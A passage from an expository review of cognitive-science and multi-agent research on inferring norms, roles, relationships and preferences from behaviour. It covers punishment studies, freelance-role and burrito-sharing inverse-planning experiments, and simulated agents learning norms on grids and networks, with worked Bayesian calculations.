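Another way to strengthen the test is to avoid mentioning norms. In *The interaction of knowledge domain and statistical evidence*, Flanagan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed 420 American and Chinese preschoolers what one person did, then asked what a new person would do. A child who thinks the first person acted on personal taste has little reason to expect the same from the second. The method reveals whether children see an action as personal or shared, but they could expect people to act alike because of common knowledge or a popular taste as well as a norm.

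### What a punishment reveals about the punisher

Tan and Ong included a desire for the judge as well as for the actor, because Casey might simply like tidy tables and ask Bailey to return the tray for that reason. After Casey's request, participants thought it more likely both that there was a norm and that Casey wanted the tray returned. Enforcement, too, can therefore come from either a norm or a desire.

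A rebuke is much weaker evidence of a rule if the person giving it might rebuke people anyway. Suppose the canteen visitor thinks a rule is as likely as not. When someone abandons a tray, most diners rebuke them 30% of the time if there is a rule and 2% of the time if there isn't, as in the earlier example. But one diner in five is a grump, who rebukes them 30% of the time either way. A rebuke is then about 4 times as likely with a rule as without one, compared with 15 times in the earlier example. After seeing a rebuke, the visitor's belief in the rule rises from 50% to 80%, and their belief that this diner is a grump rises from 20% to 32%. If the visitor already knew that there was no rule, their belief that the diner is a grump would rise to 79%.

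Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, proposed that observers make this kind of joint inference about how wrong an act is and what motivates the person who punishes it. They argued that it could explain some contradictory findings. In one earlier study they cite, when young adults learned of harsher penalties for sharing music files, those who had never shared files thought it more unethical, but those who had shared them thought it less unethical. Someone who is already sure that an act is harmless can explain a harsh penalty by doubting the people who imposed it.

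Radkani and Saxe invented societies, acts and punishments to control what participants believed beforehand. A first experiment tested 100 American adults. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in a paper also called *What people learn from punishment*, then ran four larger studies. In one story, an authority called Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated how wrong daxing was, and how just, biased and selfish Paji was, before learning what Paji did and again for each possible response.

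In the researchers' model, observers assume that an authority weighs three consequences of each response *p*, which could be a harsh punishment, a mild one or none. Leaving out some scaling constants, the utility is

U(p) = α_justice·U_justice(p) + α_target·U_target(p) + α_self·U_self(p)

U_justice is highest when the punishment fits the wrongness of the act, and falls if the punishment is too harsh or too lenient. U_target is the harm to the person punished, and U_self is what the authority gains or loses. The weights α describe the authority's motives. For example, an authority with a grudge has a negative α_target and so gets utility from hurting the target. The model assumes softmax choice, and observers jointly infer the wrongness of the act and all three weights from the authority's response.

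The first of the four studies had 358 participants. It varied whether a story described the act as wrong or harmless, described the authority as caring about justice or not, or gave no such information. When participants thought the authority cared about justice but had not been told whether the act was wrong or harmless, they rated it about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale after a punishment than after no punishment. When the authority didn't particularly care about justice, the difference was roughly half as large. Radkani and colleagues write that punishment failed to communicate wrongness in that case, but their estimates suggest that participants still learned something from it.

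When participants were already sure whether the act was wrong, they learned more about the authority. If the act was wrong, they rated an authority who punished it about 2.2 points higher on caring about justice than one who did nothing. If the act was harmless, punishing it lowered the rating by about 1.5 points compared with doing nothing, and they also thought the authority was biased against the person punished. An authority who ignored a serious wrong seemed biased in the offender's favour.

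In the second study, 535 participants were also told whether the authority was an ally or a competitor of the person caught. They learned more about how wrong the act was when an ally punished it or a competitor let it pass, although this effect fell just short of statistical significance when they already knew that the authority cared about justice. Likewise, a visitor to the canteen should take a rebuke more seriously if it comes from a friend of the person being rebuked.

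In the third study, 361 participants read stories in which punishing went against the authority's own interests, served them or did neither. Participants saw authorities who acted against their own interests as less selfish and more concerned with justice. The model predicted the effect on selfishness but not the general rise in the justice ratings. It also didn't predict that participants tended to see unjust responses as selfish even when the authority gained nothing, perhaps because people don't think of justice and selfishness as fully separate motives.

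With its settings fixed from the first study, the model predicted the average changes in belief in the second and third studies with correlations of 0.87 for wrongness, 0.77 for justice, 0.90 for bias and 0.65 for selfishness. Simple regressions that used only the harm to the target, with or without the authority's gains and losses, did worse on all four. This is good evidence that people's beliefs about the act and about the authority affect each other, but weaker evidence that people calculate these effects as the model does, because the regressions could not represent the effects at all.

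Joint inference can also leave people disagreeing after they all see the same punishments. In the fourth study, participants read that an authority had harshly punished four people for daxing on four consecutive days. Participants who initially believed that daxing was wrong and those who initially trusted the authority both came to think that daxing was wrong and the authority just. But after all four punishments, participants who initially believed that daxing was harmless still rated its wrongness 2 points lower than the first group did. They also rated the authority's concern for justice about 1.7 points lower, although neither group had known anything about the authority beforehand.

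A canteen worker's rebuke to someone who leaves a tray could divide observers in the same way. A visitor who is unsure about the rule will probably learn it from the rebuke, while one who is convinced that leaving trays is fine may only conclude that the staff are unpleasant. Further rebukes may not persuade the second visitor, since unpleasant staff would be expected to give them anyway.

The studies measured how wrong people thought an act was, which isn't quite the same as whether a norm exists. Someone can think a rule about trays is silly and still be sure it applies to them. Like Tan and Ong, the researchers relied on written stories and American adults' stated beliefs, and did not test whether participants would avoid the punished act themselves.

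People who punish may also consider how each choice will affect observers' views of their motives, as Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe model in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*. A member of staff might rebuke a friend for leaving a tray, or let a rival off, to avoid looking biased. An observer who knows this can't assume that a decision to rebuke someone simply reflects the rule.

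## Experiments on jobs and relationships

A waiter carries trays because it is his job, and two people may eat from one plate because they are a couple. We can infer little about anyone's tastes from these behaviours, and they don't follow from a rule that applies to everyone in the room. Several experiments have tested whether people take causes such as jobs and relationships into account when they judge what someone wants.

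In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that people explain constrained behaviour by roles and the rule-like expectations that come with them. They call this the institutional stance. Psychologists usually credit people with a mentalistic stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires, and which Jara-Ettinger and Dunham think suits unconstrained behaviour. To predict that a driver will stop at the next bus stop, for example, a passenger needs to know what drivers are supposed to do, and hardly anything about this driver's wishes. On their account, people build a model of a group by combining roles, much as speakers build sentences by combining words. They think this ability appears early in childhood, and that other social species have precursors of it but only humans have it in full.

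The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints commentaries by other researchers on its main articles. The journal was still inviting commentaries at the end of 2025, according to a blog post by Bownds (2025) that is also titled *The Institutional Stance*.

If you know a person's role, you can predict what they will do without having watched them before. Aaron Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger tested this in *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior* by timing 300 people as they read short stories a few words at a time. In one story, the reader puts money and a pack of gum on a shop counter, and someone takes one of them and says "Thank you". Across three such stories, participants read the final words about 0.4 seconds faster when a person in a role did something expected, such as a cashier taking the money, than when that person did something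 odd, such as taking the gum. They also read the final words about 0.45 seconds faster when the person in the role did the expected thing than when a friend or customer did it.

Roles affected memory too. When later asked who had acted, participants were right 91% of the time if a cashier, mechanic or waiter had done their usual job, but only 70% of the time if a friend or customer had done it instead. Familiar pairs of words, such as "mechanic" and "car keys", may explain some of the difference in speed. The study also gave each person a single obvious reason to act, whereas people at work often have several.

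### Four choices by a freelance worker

A volunteer on a building site can hammer nails, paint walls or look at their phone. If they paint, they may enjoy painting or may want to do their share. Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce the problem in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents*. Personal preference, the role, or any mixture of the two could explain everything that someone in a role does.

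In the experiments, an agent called Teal can do four tasks, but each hour it is offered only two of them and picks one. Two of the tasks count as freelance work and pay a fixed amount, while the others pay nothing, though Teal may still enjoy them. Participants watch four choices, then rate how much Teal cares about the job and how much it likes each task.

The researchers' model gives every task *t* a personal reward, and adds a role reward if the task is paid:

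R(t) = R_personal(t) + R_role·w(t)

Here w(t) is 1 for a paid task and 0 for an unpaid one. Before seeing any choices, the observer considers every personal reward between −1 and 1 equally likely, and every role reward between 0 and 1. The observer uses softmax choice to calculate the probability of each decision, then Bayes' rule to get a joint posterior over all five rewards. The researchers estimated this posterior by drawing 10,000 random sets of rewards and giving more weight to those that made the agent's choices more probable.

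They compared this model with two counting rules. The frequency rule scores a task by how often the agent chose it, and scores how much the agent cares about the job by how often it chose any paid task. The ratio rule divides each count by the number of times the agent could have made that choice. Under the ratio rule, a task that the agent chose both times it was offered scores higher than one it chose two times out of four.

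Suppose the two paid tasks involve test tubes and a microscope, and one of the two unpaid tasks involves paints. An agent chooses the test tubes over each of the other three tasks, and the paints over the microscope. It may like test tubes best and paints second best, or it may care about the job but hate the microscope so much that it would rather paint without pay.

A simplified version of the model can be worked out by hand. Each personal reward is either −1 (dislike) or 1 (like), the role reward is either 0 or 1, and β is 1. This gives 32 combinations, all equally likely beforehand. An agent that cares about the job and likes only the test tubes and paints would make these four choices with probability 0.45. An agent that doesn't care about the job and likes everything except the test tubes would make them with probability 0.0008. Summing over all 32 combinations gives the results below.

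| What the observer judges | Simplified Bayesian model (starting at 50%) | Frequency rule | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the test tubes (paid) | 89% | 3 | 1 |
| Likes the paints (unpaid) | 60% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Likes the other unpaid task | 38% | 0 | 0 |
| Likes the microscope (paid) | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| Cares about the job | 52% | 3 | 0.75 |

Both counting rules give the microscope and the other unpaid task a score of zero. The Bayesian model separates them because the agent turned down the microscope twice, once in favour of an unpaid task, but turned down the other task only once, in favour of a paid one.

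The agent did paid work in three of the four hours, but the model's probability that the agent cares about the job barely rises. When the agent chose between the test tubes and the microscope, both tasks paid, so pay made no difference to that choice. Its liking for test tubes can explain its other two paid choices, and its choice of the paints over the microscope is evidence that it doesn't care much about the job.

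An observer who knew how much the agent cared about the job would interpret the same choices differently. If the agent didn't care, the observer would put the probability that the agent likes test tubes at 92%. If it did care, this would fall to 87%, because the pay would already explain part of the choice. The probability that the agent likes the paints would rise from 52% to 67%, because it gave up something it valued to paint.

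The models disagree most clearly about an agent that is offered only the two paid tasks. Both counting rules give it the highest possible score for caring about the job. In the Bayesian model, the role reward adds the same amount to both options, so the observer learns nothing about that reward.

### Counting as a rival to Bayesian inference

In the first experiment, 50 American adults judged 21 agents. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.87, the ratio rule's at 0.89 and the frequency rule's at 0.92. The two counting rules did not fit the ratings significantly better than the Bayesian model. This result can't show how participants reached their judgments, because the models made similar predictions for these agents. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the ratio rule's and at 0.81 with the frequency rule's.

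The strongest evidence for the Bayesian model in this experiment comes from judgments that get the same score under a counting rule. Each rule produces only a handful of different scores, so many judgments are tied. In five of the six largest groups of tied judgments, the Bayesian model still predicted which ratings were higher, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.71.

For the second experiment, the researchers selected 20 patterns of choices from 1,365 possible patterns so that the Bayesian model's predictions were almost unrelated to those of either rule. They showed these patterns to 50 new participants. This time, the frequency rule correlated with the average ratings at 0.95, the ratio rule at 0.31 and the Bayesian model at 0.16, which was not significantly different from zero. The frequency rule's simple counts therefore accounted for about 90% of the variation in the average ratings.

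Participants departed from counting in one way that the Bayesian model predicts. When an agent had chosen a paid and an unpaid task equally often, they tended to think it liked the paid task less. This is explaining away, because the job accounts for some of the agent's choices of the paid task. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated with ratings at 0.71 and 0.75 within two of the four large groups that shared a frequency score, but the correlations in the other two were small and not significant. The researchers had not planned this analysis.

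Baker and colleagues conclude that people mix strategies. People may start with a quick count and refine it by Bayesian inference, or they may count in a more sophisticated way, for example by counting how often an agent chose each task and then subtracting a little from the counts for paid tasks. The experiments do not test such a rule, which might explain most of what the frequency rule misses.

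Counting is often a good shortcut. Across all 1,365 patterns, the frequency rule's scores correlated at 0.74 with the Bayesian model's. But the second experiment suggests that people also count when the shortcut fails, and so can mistake a lack of options for enthusiasm. Someone who judged soldiers this way would think a conscript was as keen to serve as a volunteer. The task may have encouraged counting, since participants had to give 100 ratings of very similar sets of choices.

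If people often count, other successes of Bayesian models are less impressive unless researchers have ruled out counting. Duan and colleagues could not clearly rule it out for their animations.

### Sharing food with a colleague or a partner

Relationships can also explain behaviour that would otherwise look like a preference. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* reports six experiments with 1,554 American adults. The researchers preregistered all six, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. In one story, two people stop at a burrito truck. They might leave without a burrito, fetch a knife and divide one, or take turns biting into the same one.

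In the researchers' model, the cost of an action has two parts. Effort depends on the physical surroundings, such as how far away the knives are. Discomfort depends on the relationship. The utility of an action to the pair is

U(a) = w_v·d·g(a) − w_e·effort(a) − w_d·risk(a)·(1 − I)^γ

Here *d* is how much the two people want the outcome, and g(a) is how fully the action achieves it. The risk of an action is how much it exposes people to each other, whatever their relationship. Biting into the same burrito has a high risk because it transfers saliva. *I* is intimacy, which ranges from 0 for the most formal relationships to 1 for the closest, where discomfort disappears. The exponent γ controls how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises, and the weights *w* set how much each part matters.

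Suppose a burrito is worth 4 units to a pair who really want it and 1 unit to a pair who barely do. Fetching a knife takes 2 units of effort. Taking turns to bite causes colleagues 3 units of discomfort and partners none. With β at 1, colleagues who really want the burrito will take turns with probability 0.24, and colleagues who barely want it with probability 0.09. For partners, the probabilities are 0.87 and 0.67.

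An observer who was initially 50% sure that a pair really wanted the burrito would become 73% sure after seeing colleagues share bites, but only 57% sure after seeing partners do so, because partners lose little by sharing. If the pair walked away instead, the observer's estimate would fall to 12% for colleagues and 6% for partners. It would fall further for partners because they could easily have shared the burrito.

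An observer can also use the same numbers to work out the relationship. Suppose the observer thinks the pair are as likely to be partners as colleagues, then sees them share bites. In the last two rows of the table, the nearest knife is so far away that getting it takes 6 units of effort.

| What the observer knows | Probability that the pair are partners |
|---|---|
| They barely want the burrito, and knives are close by | 88% |
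| They really want the burrito, and knives are close by | 78% |
| They barely want the burrito, and knives are far away | 86% |
| They really want the burrito, and knives are far away | 58% |

Sharing bites is weak evidence of a close relationship when hungry colleagues would have had little choice but to do the same.

In the first two experiments, the researchers told participants what the relationship was. Participants took sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was formal, and took not sharing as stronger evidence of indifference when it was intimate. When participants didn't know where the knives were, they also used the relationship to guess how hard it would be to get one. If people in a formal relationship bit into the same burrito, participants were more likely to suppose that fetching a knife would have been a lot of trouble.

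The next two experiments gave participants information about desire and asked about the relationship. Riskier sharing made the pair seem closer, but less so if they were very hungry or if a safer way of sharing would have taken more effort. The final two experiments replaced food with other kinds of exposure, such as borrowing a lip balm, sleeping under one blanket, revealing salaries or lending each other an unlocked phone. Participants reasoned in much the same way about all of these. Weights estimated from the food stories predicted judgments about the new stories with a correlation of 0.977.

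### How much the relationship adds

The full model's predictions correlated with participants' average changes in belief at 0.991 for inferences from a known relationship, 0.987 for inferences about the relationship, and 0.988 for the stories without food. The researchers compared it with two simpler models. The first left out discomfort, as standard inverse-planning models do. Its predictions about desire were almost the same for every relationship, and it could not infer a relationship. The second kept only discomfort and treated a risky action as a direct sign of intimacy. It correctly predicted which actions would make a pair seem closer, but unlike the full model, it did not predict how this depended on hunger or on the distance to the knives.

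These correlations describe averages over many people and stories. Individual answers varied far more. Differences between the stories and conditions explained 24% to 50% of that variation, depending on the experiment and the question. The rest was among participants who had read the same story in the same condition.

The comparison with simpler models is closer when the models predict individual answers, which was the main test in the researchers' original plan. They later made the correlations their main measure and changed the model. In the planned version, the observer gives equal weight to every alternative action. In the revised version, when an action is surprising, the observer gives more weight to the alternatives most relevant to the question. The planned version of the full model did no better than the model without discomfort in two of the six experiments. In both, participants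 knew the relationship and had to infer desire and the physical surroundings. The revised version did better than that model in all six, but the researchers chose the revision after seeing where the planned version went wrong.

In one experiment, participants knew how hungry the pair were and where the knives were, and had to infer only the relationship. The full model predicted individual answers only slightly better than the model that kept only discomfort. Someone who assumes that people who share saliva are close will usually reach much the same answer as someone who also considers hunger and effort. As with counting, a simple cue accounts for most of the answers, and carefully chosen cases show where people go beyond it.

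### A language model that supplies the alternatives

What an action reveals depends on what else the person could have done. Sharing the last burrito from a truck that is about to close is weaker evidence about a relationship than sharing one when there are plenty. In most inverse-planning experiments, researchers list the options themselves or use a maze, where the possible moves are obvious, but a story about everyday life doesn't come with a list of options.

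The researchers gave Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, the story, the observed action and the question that participants had to answer, and asked it for other things the characters might plausibly have done. It usually suggested two to four. In a separate step, Llama rated each action from 0 to 6 on how well the action achieved the goal, how much effort it took and how much it exposed the characters to each other. The inverse-planning model then used these ratings to calculate utilities and infer the hidden causes. Because the suggestions varied, the researchers repeated the first step 20 times for each story and condition.

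This lets researchers test inverse planning on written stories without coding every option by hand. It also makes the calculation manageable, since the observer compares a few relevant actions instead of everything the characters could have done. But the researchers did not check whether people think of the same alternatives or would rate them the same way. They argue this doesn't matter for their purposes, because all the models they compared used the same alternatives and ratings.

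That is a good reason to trust the comparison between the models. It is less clear how much of the close fit to people's judgments comes from inverse planning. The language model's ratings already contained some of the necessary social knowledge, such as the fact that sharing a burrito is more intimate than dividing it with a knife. The language model could also choose different alternatives for colleagues and partners. This was the only way the relationship affected the predictions of the model that left out discomfort, and the effect was small.

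The ratings also come from one culture, since the researchers told the language model to answer as an ordinary adult from the United States and all their participants lived there. They note that eating from a common dish, greeting a new acquaintance with a kiss on the cheek and talking about one's salary are normal in some communities even between people who barely know each other. A visitor to such a community who relied on American ratings would overestimate how close people are. The researchers have not yet tested their suggestion that people across cultures disagree about which actions cause discomfort, but that closeness may reduce it in much the same way.

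### How far jobs and relationships resemble norms

The freelance worker's role reward enters the formula in much the same way as a norm. Softmax choice depends only on differences in utility, so rewarding every paid task has the same effect as penalising every unpaid one. But the joint model's penalty comes from a rule that everyone in the canteen shares, whereas the role reward measures how much one agent cares about its job. An observer who learns that Teal is a dedicated freelancer therefore learns nothing about how dedicated the next freelancer is.

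The freelance job also lacks much of what makes something a norm. Nobody expects Teal to take the paid tasks, and nobody objects if it paints instead. Participants may have taken "caring about the job" to mean only wanting the money, which is a preference. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people can have many reasons for doing a job, including money and status, and plan to study them separately. A scenario in which a doctor stays late with a patient would test obligation better, because other people would blame the doctor for leaving.

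A relationship is more like a norm in this respect, since people who share food too freely with a colleague may seem inappropriate. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* assumes that everyone knows that closeness makes risky actions more comfortable, but that some pairs are closer than others. The observer therefore knows the rule, roughly that people shouldn't share saliva unless they are close, and has to work out which pairs are close enough. In the canteen, by contrast, the visitor knows that all the diners are in the same position and has to work out whether there is a rule.

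Discomfort can also have causes unrelated to any rule. The researchers suggest that it might come from fear of contamination, a sense of threat or worry about one's reputation, and their model doesn't distinguish between these. Two colleagues may fetch a knife because they find sharing saliva disgusting, even if nobody would think worse of them for sharing it. The researchers did not ask participants whether they thought anyone would disapprove.

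The model also treats the two people as a single planner with one desire for the food. This suits friends who both want the burrito, but it can't represent a junior employee who shares bites with the boss because refusing would be awkward. An observer would need to model the two people separately to distinguish the employee's taste from the pressure to share. The researchers recognise that this matters when one person takes part reluctantly.

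In both sets of experiments, participants also began with information that a newcomer would have to discover. In the job experiments, they knew which tasks belonged to the job, that the agent had taken it on, and what the agent's other options were each hour. In the stories about food, they knew either the relationship or how much the pair wanted the food, and the researchers had explained the difference between formal and intimate relationships at the start. A visitor who sees someone carrying six trays in the canteen doesn't know whether that person works there or, if they do, whether their job includes clearing tables. Some artificial agents in simulated communities have to learn such role-specific obligations from behaviour.

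People can work out some of this structure for themselves. In the first experiment of *Inferring the internal structure of groups through the integration of statistical learning* (Davis, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham, 2026), 433 participants watched short animations of five characters who interacted eight times. In each interaction, one character gave another an order, invited them to socialise or asked for their advice, and the other accepted or refused. Participants then judged how likely each of four diagrams was to show the group's true structure, such as who was in charge of whom.

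The researchers' Bayesian model combines assumptions about particular relationships with a general method for grouping characters who behave alike. One assumption, for instance, is that superiors give orders to their subordinates, who usually obey. The model closely matched participants' judgments, and Davis and colleagues report that simpler accounts based on surface cues could not explain those judgments.

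Counting therefore seems to explain much less here than it did with the freelance worker, possibly because participants also had to predict how characters would behave after the group changed. The number of times two people have interacted is a poor guide to that once one of their superiors has left. But the participants also had a good deal of help. They learned beforehand what each type of interaction meant, and in the first experiment they only had to compare four possible structures, whereas most newcomers have to think of the possibilities themselves.

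A similar change would be a good test of how people think about jobs. Baker and colleagues plan to ask people what they expect an agent to do after it leaves its role. If people treat the job as a cause separate from the agent's tastes, they should expect that a freelancer who chose the microscope mainly for the pay will give it up. If people only count past choices, they should expect the agent to keep choosing whatever it chose most often.

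## Simulated communities with known rules

In a simulated community, researchers write the norms themselves, hide them from a newcomer, let it watch the others for a while, and then check what it has learned against those norms. They couldn't check participants' answers this way in the job experiments, because Teal was invented and had no real tastes. They could only compare people's judgments about Teal with a model's.

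Knowing the real norms lets researchers count how often the newcomer misses one and how often it accepts a rule that nobody follows. Recall is the share of the real norms that the newcomer accepts, and precision is the share of the rules it accepts that are real. A canteen visitor who believed every rule that came to mind would have perfect recall but very low precision.

### Travellers on a network

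*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) tests a learner that observes agents travelling through a network of 35 points. A norm might forbid visiting a point, or require anyone who reaches one point to go to a particular point next. The learner is given each agent's destination and every route there, so it doesn't have to infer what anyone wants. For each candidate norm, it tracks the odds that the norm holds against there being no norms.

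Suppose a traveller can reach a destination by four equally good routes, and a candidate norm forbids one of them. If there are no norms, the traveller takes each route with probability 0.25. If the norm exists and travellers obey it 99% of the time, the probability of each permitted route rises to 0.33. A trip along a permitted route multiplies the odds of the norm by only 1.33, while a trip along the forbidden route divides them by 100.

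Sanctions provide much stronger evidence. The learner assumes that other agents notice and punish nearly every violation, and that they punish an innocent traveller 1% of the time. With the researchers' settings, a sanction just after someone breaks a candidate norm multiplies the norm's odds by 98, and an unpunished violation divides them by 50.

After watching 20 trips, the learner adopted the 18 likeliest norms and planned routes under them. About 65% of these routes complied with the real norms, and the adopted norms permitted about 96% of all compliant routes. Cranefield and colleagues scored behaviour this way because different norms can have the same effect. If every route to a destination passes through point B or point C, forbidding B is the same as requiring C.

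Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, report that the earlier test had 1,932 candidate norms, seven of them real. They replaced this fixed list with a grammar that can generate an unlimited number of norms, and searched those norms by sampling. In their main test, a robot arm moved blocks between three zones. The hidden norm was that after putting a red block in zone 1, the robot had to put the next block in zone 2, or in either zone 2 or zone 3 if that block was square.

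When the robot ignored the norm at most a quarter of the time, the most probable norm in the sample was the true one or an equivalent. The probabilities were less reliable. A standard measure of disagreement between separate runs of the sampler should fall towards 1 as the runs get longer, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24.

In both studies, the observed agents have tasks but no preferences about how to do them. They choose at random among the permitted ways, so the learner does not have to account for agents avoiding a route because they dislike it.

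### Apples, territory and a dirty river

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan study norms among agents with their own interests. The agents live on a grid, gain 1 unit for each apple they eat and lose 0.01 units for each action. Apples grow back faster when other apples surround them, and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Someone has to clean the river, but doing so takes time away from eating apples. Visible markings assign parts of the grid to particular agents as their territory, but others can still enter. Each agent's appearance shows its role: cleaner, farmer or egalitarian.

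Game theorists call this kind of world a Markov game. At each step every agent acts, their actions together change the state of the world, and each agent collects its own reward. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's norm-augmented Markov game gives each agent two more things: beliefs about which norms hold, and a cost for breaking them. The reward to agent *i* for a step becomes

R′_i = R_i(s, a, s′) − Σ P_i(v)·C_i(v)·v(h)

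where action *a* changes the state of the world from *s* to *s′*, and the sum runs over the candidate norms *v*. P_i(v) is the agent's current belief in the norm, C_i(v) is what a violation costs the agent, and v(h) is 1 if the agent's history *h* violates the norm and 0 if it doesn't. With one norm that everyone is sure of, this is the joint model's utility formula again.

The belief P_i(v) is the probability that the agents, taken together, will comply with *v* nearly all the time. This definition doesn't require anyone to expect or approve of compliance, whereas Bicchieri's account does, so a habit that every agent happens to share would count as a norm.

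The candidate norms come from a small formal language. A prohibition specifies an action and the circumstances that make it forbidden. For example, an agent must not move to a cell that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For instance, if an agent looks like a cleaner and more than 30% of the river is dirty, the agent must clean the river within 20 steps.

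The full list has 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, many of them nearly identical. For instance, 21 of the obligations are versions of the duty to clean the river, one for each combination of seven levels of dirt and three roles. Other rules are arbitrary, such as a rule against moving while facing north.

### Planning with norms

An agent plans in one of two modes. Normally it ignores obligations and looks for the actions that bring the most reward, after subtracting the penalty for any prohibition it would break. Once an obligation's trigger occurs, the agent adopts the obligation's goal. Reaching the goal is worth 1 unit, and prohibitions still apply. If several obligations are waiting, the agent deals with them in the order they arose.

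This division keeps planning manageable, since the agent doesn't have to prepare for every duty that might come up. But an agent eating apples doesn't foresee that a duty to clean the river is about to interrupt it.

Agents also need a way to act on norms they are unsure about. One method is for an agent to follow a norm only once its probability reaches 95%. The other is for the agent to sample a set of norms from its beliefs, follow that set for a fixed number of steps, then sample again. An agent that is 30% sure of a norm will then follow it about 30% of the time, which lets the agent try out norms that may not exist.

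### Scoring a rule by what a planner would do

The newcomer uses the same planner to interpret the other agents. The mean-field update uses the probability of an observed action if a given norm were the only one in force, and the planner supplies it:

P(a | s, v) ∝ exp(Q_v(s, a))

Q_v(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and plans well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent chooses actions by softmax with β = 1.

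Suppose an agent stands next to an apple in a neighbour's territory and can take it or walk on. This example ignores everything that happens later. Without a norm, taking the apple is better by 1 unit, so the agent takes it with probability 73%. Breaking a norm against taking it subtracts 1 unit, which makes the two options equally good and lowers the probability to 50%. Walking on is therefore 1.9 times as likely with the norm as without it. The newcomer initially gives each candidate norm a probability of 5% and accepts a norm at 95%, so the odds must rise by a factor of 361. In this simplified case, ten refusals in a row would be enough for the newcomer to accept the norm.

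The calculation depends on knowing what the apple is worth to the agent that refused it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's framework allows agents to have different rewards, but in the paper's appendix all agents have the same rewards of 1 for an apple and −0.01 for an action. The newcomer takes these values as known and infers only the norms. The experiments therefore show how well a learner can find the norms when it already knows everyone's preferences. A learner that also had to infer the preferences would probably do worse.

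They also prevent the newcomer from recognising an unusual taste. Suppose one agent dislikes apples and walks past ten of them. The joint model could explain this by the agent's individual reward. The newcomer can explain it only by a norm or by chance, so it would become more confident in one of its 68 candidate rules, that nobody may step on a cell with an apple. The reward-only observer in the canteen made the opposite mistake of treating a rule as a taste.

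### What the newcomer learned

In the main experiment, the newcomer joined three experienced agents, one in each role. The experienced agents were certain of five norms. Two were prohibitions that protected other agents' territory and thinly stocked orchards, and three were obligations, including the cleaner's duty to clean and a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. Each episode lasted 300 steps. The researchers ran each condition 13 times, enough to detect only large effects.

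The newcomer learned most of the five norms within those 300 steps. Model-free learners, which learn norms from sanctions by trial and error, have needed millions of steps, but they start without a planner or a list of candidate rules.

| Steps watched | Recall | Precision | Real norms accepted (estimate) | False rules accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
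| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The last two columns are calculated from the average scores, so they are approximate. By the end, the newcomer had accepted about four of the five real norms, along with about nine rules that nobody was following. Watching for longer helped it find real norms, but it picked up false rules faster than real ones.

The number of false rules hardly depended on the number of real norms. With one norm in force, precision was 0.06 and recall 0.57, which again implies about nine false rules. With two, three or four norms, there were 11 or 12 false rules.

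When the experienced agents followed all five real norms, the group collected more apples and few orchards dried up. Without norms, the share of dried-up orchards rose quickly. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the cleaning duties. Protecting thinly stocked orchards had little effect, perhaps because the agents lost as much by leaving apples uneaten as they gained in later harvests.

### Obligations that are hard to fulfil

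The newcomer was worst at inferring the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner. Its average belief in it was only about 0.4 after 300 steps, although the farmer was certain of it. The farmer had to chase the cleaner across the grid to pay and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that there was no obligation.

The mistake comes from expecting anyone with an obligation to fulfil it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the newcomer expects an obliged farmer to pay before the deadline 80% of the time, and a farmer with no obligation to pay 5% of the time. Each payment multiplies the newcomer's odds that the obligation exists by 16, and each missed deadline divides them by 4.75. If the cleaner is so hard to catch that the farmer meets only four of ten deadlines, the newcomer's belief in the obligation rises from 5% to only 23%. A newcomer who knew that willing farmers succeed only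 40% of the time would reach 93% from the same ten deadlines.

A better learner would count attempts to pay as evidence of the obligation, because a farmer that runs after a cleaner behaves as if it has to pay, whether or not it catches up. The newcomer already scores every step, so the chase may be why its belief in the obligation rose even to 0.4. But this figure is an average over 13 runs, and the newcomer may have been nearly certain of the obligation in some and dismissed it in others.

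Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that people often treat obligations as real even when they are hard to meet. If diners in a canteen search for space on a full tray rack, give up and leave their trays on the floor beside it, a visitor who sees this should not take it as evidence against a tray-return rule.

### Prohibitions that agents fulfil by accident

The newcomer also learned a rule that no agent was following, which forbade moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. Regular cleaning kept the river below that level, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was that dirty.

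The false rule probably gained support, even though it never applied, because agents plan ahead. Agents would seem to act the same way with or without such a rule, but an agent that would have to stand still beside a filthy river has a reason to keep the river clean. Cleaning therefore fits the false rule better than it fits having no rule. The cleaner was actually acting on its duty to clean, but the newcomer ignores that duty when it judges any other rule.

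Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases accidentally fulfilled prohibitions and count them as errors. Under their own definition of a norm, however, the newcomer's inference had some justification, because every agent always complied with the rule. The agents had no belief in the rule, but a definition based only on compliance does not consider belief.

In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2013), Oren and Meneguzzi developed an earlier method, for travellers on a network, that also infers prohibitions from the states that agents avoid. They argue that false prohibitions on states that norm-following agents can't reach do no harm in practice, but that holds only while conditions stay the same. If the cleaner disappeared and the dirt rose past 55%, a newcomer that believed the rule would stand still when somebody needed to walk to the river and clean it.

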